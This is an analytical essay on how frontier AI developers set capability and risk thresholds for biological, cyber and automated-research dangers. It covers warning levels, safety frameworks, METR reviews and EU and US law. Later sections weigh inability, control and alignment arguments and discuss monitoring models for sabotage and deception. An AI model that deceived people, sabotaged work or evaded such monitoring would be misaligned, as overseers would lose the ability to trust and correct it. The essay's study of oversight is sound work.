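|---|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
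| Separate warning threshold | None | None, but "High" comes before "Critical" | Alert threshold |
| Timing | Risk report every 3–6 months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable model it releases | Tests before the release of a frontier model | Regular tests, plus tests of models that seem exceptionally more capable |
| Response | Planned safeguards, with stricter measures recommended for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | Safeguards and a review of the safety case before release |

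None of the three biology thresholds contains a number. They use the words "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", so two experts could look at the same results and disagree. The third property that the Pattern Labs researchers recommended was meant to prevent this.

OpenAI's High level can serve as a warning for Critical, but only if the gap between them is wide enough. Reaching High can also lead OpenAI to restrict who can use an ability without withdrawing it altogether. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which reached High and is offered only to vetted defenders. In testing, it answered 95% of requests for advanced hacking work, while the general version, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5%.

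Anthropic used to have something closer to a warning threshold. In 2024 it turned its threshold for models that could copy and sustain themselves into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more tests and faster work on safeguards. In March 2025 it split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached that level, and the assessments were more subjective than it wanted. It rewrote the policy two weeks later, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic now says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for this risk.

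The rewrite also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it both has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

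Anthropic's current policy covers two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, the ability that led the company to restrict access to Mythos Preview. A company can evidently respond to a danger without a formal threshold, but outsiders then have no published standard for judging the response.

### How much risk is too much?

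All these thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

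Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they limit what people care about, but estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

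An invented example shows what this would involve. Suppose society will accept one additional successful biological attack per 1,000 years. Ten people a year seriously attempt one, and barriers outside the laboratory stop 95% of those who succeed inside it. A model may then raise an attacker's chance of laboratory success by at most

0.001 / (10 × 0.05) = 0.002,

or 0.2 percentage points. If only one person a year made an attempt, the limit would be 2 points. Nobody knows the number of attempts to within a factor of ten, so the capability threshold is just as uncertain. Nor could existing trials show that a model was below either limit. The laboratory trial with 153 novices could not rule out a gain of 6.9 points.

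Companies may avoid numbers because the calculation is difficult, but leaving them out hides how much risk the companies are accepting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

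Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. However, the researchers scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and finished the review before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

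Anthropic says it relies on judgement because its most accurate tests change too often to write into a policy. That is a fair reason for not naming a particular test, but a weaker one for not stating the assumed pace of progress or the time needed to respond, since a company could update both whenever they changed.

### Two precautions in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, including filters for dangerous requests and tighter protection against theft of the model. The company could no longer clearly rule out that the model had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not determined that it had. In one of its trials, participants planning how to acquire such weapons scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone.

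Anthropic had fairly good warning. It was already building these safeguards seven months earlier, in October 2024, and it said in February 2025 that its next model might well need them.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use software, as having High capability in biology. It did so without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Five months earlier, it had said its models were on the cusp of that ability.

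Both companies therefore acted on a low probability of danger, which is consistent with the decision rule for false alarms when a missed danger would be far worse than a false alarm. The laboratory trial later found no significant benefit from models of the same generation, so the precautions may have come early. But the trial was too small to show that the precautions were unnecessary, and the safeguards were in place when better models arrived.

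The safeguards did not always work as intended. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers and revised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of weapon. A warning threshold gives a company time to install safeguards but does not show whether they work.

### Astra and Mythos 5.2

OpenAI had less time with Astra. Sol came out in July 2026, and Axios reports that the next month the company delayed Astra's release after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. OpenAI said, more cautiously, that it could not rule out that Astra would reach Critical.

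To count as Critical under the April 2025 framework, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In later outside tests, Astra succeeded in every completed run on AISI's Zero Energy network but solved none of Irregular's elite challenges. The delay was therefore another precaution taken before anyone had shown that the model met the full definition.

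Delaying a release does not prevent every danger, and OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during development for models rated Critical. The Hugging Face breach in July had shown why these are needed, because a check made only before release would have come too late.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, from the design of a weapon through to its use. Anthropic estimates that there may be only hundreds of these experts in the world.

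Nobody can safely test that ability from start to finish, so evaluators have to judge it from partial tasks and expert opinion. A model that failed at only one stage could still be dangerous, because a well-funded team might complete that stage itself.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt seems justified, because even a perfect test of Mythos 5.2 would be weak evidence about its successor.

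### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's threshold for automated research allows for forecasts and can be met in two ways. The first requires a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the increase and the trend seeming likely to speed up further.

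*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what happened as the company approached that level. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. On 2 November it told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 9 November it published its assessment that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

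Relying on expectations was sensible, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them and a company that waits for a confirmed trend will be late. But Zinner found no public account of which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

Even the measured acceleration was hard to interpret. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed this threshold, which METR calls an early warning threshold. Using figures from the private version of the report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97, just short of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed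 the threshold in July.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter when METR's own later estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had also revised the definition twice in 2026. In April it clarified that it meant twice the progress in AI, not twice the productivity of its researchers. In July it excluded cases where AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

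These revisions have reasonable explanations, and the second reflects a real distinction between steady progress and progress that feeds on itself. But they make the threshold less useful as a warning, because someone who had planned around the April wording might have expected a warning that the July wording no longer required.

Crossing the threshold does not stop development. Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment more systematically, and keep records of all critical AI development, which AI systems will search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. At least one outside expert must review its reports on this work. In its November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

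### Safe because it can't

The simplest case for releasing a model is that it is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. Stelling and colleagues distinguish this inability argument from a control argument, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it, and an alignment argument, that the model is unlikely to try.

An inability argument holds even if safeguards fail or the model has bad intentions, and people can check it without understanding the model's motives. It is very strong when a model fails every part of a task, including easy versions, even with good tools and a large computing budget. It is much weaker when the model passes most of the parts.

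Anthropic's policy allows the case that a model won't carry out sabotage to "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first, while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the company expects to need monitoring, restrictions on what models can do internally, and evidence that they don't tend to deceive people.

METR's reviews suggest that these other arguments are not yet strong enough to replace those based on limited abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods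 would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

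An earlier review shows that an inability argument can be correct even when the evidence given for it is poor. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted this conclusion but judged that the report did not adequately support it. The review accepted it because evidence that emerged after Anthropic's decision showed that the model lacked the necessary ability. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had become too easy to be informative, and the company was less sure that this risk was low.

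Inability arguments also become outdated. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review 97 days after the date the risk report covers. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models' horizon would have grown by about 85% in that time. Anthropic allows up to six months between risk reports, and at the same pace the horizon would more than triple over that period. The company reduces this problem by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

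Mowshowitz's worry about step changes applies here too. Anthropic partly concedes it in the misalignment discussion of its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". To be honest, a developer who argues that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous would therefore have to state how much better the model could become before the argument failed, and how soon that might happen. Anthropic tried to do this with its sixfold buffer, which it later abandoned.

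### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety margin. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and estimate when they will reach the next level.

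Companies must also leave an appropriate safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty: capabilities may improve after the assessment, tests may fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards may not work. The first two correspond to terms in the margin formula. The code does not set the size of the margin, so a company could comply with a small margin if it could justify that size to the EU's AI Office.

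California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. It covers models used inside the company as well as released ones. The law lets each company choose its own thresholds and does not require a separate warning level. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but it does not set a common danger level.

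Californian companies can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because a precise threshold is easier to enforce than a vague one, the penalty gives companies a reason to keep their wording vague.
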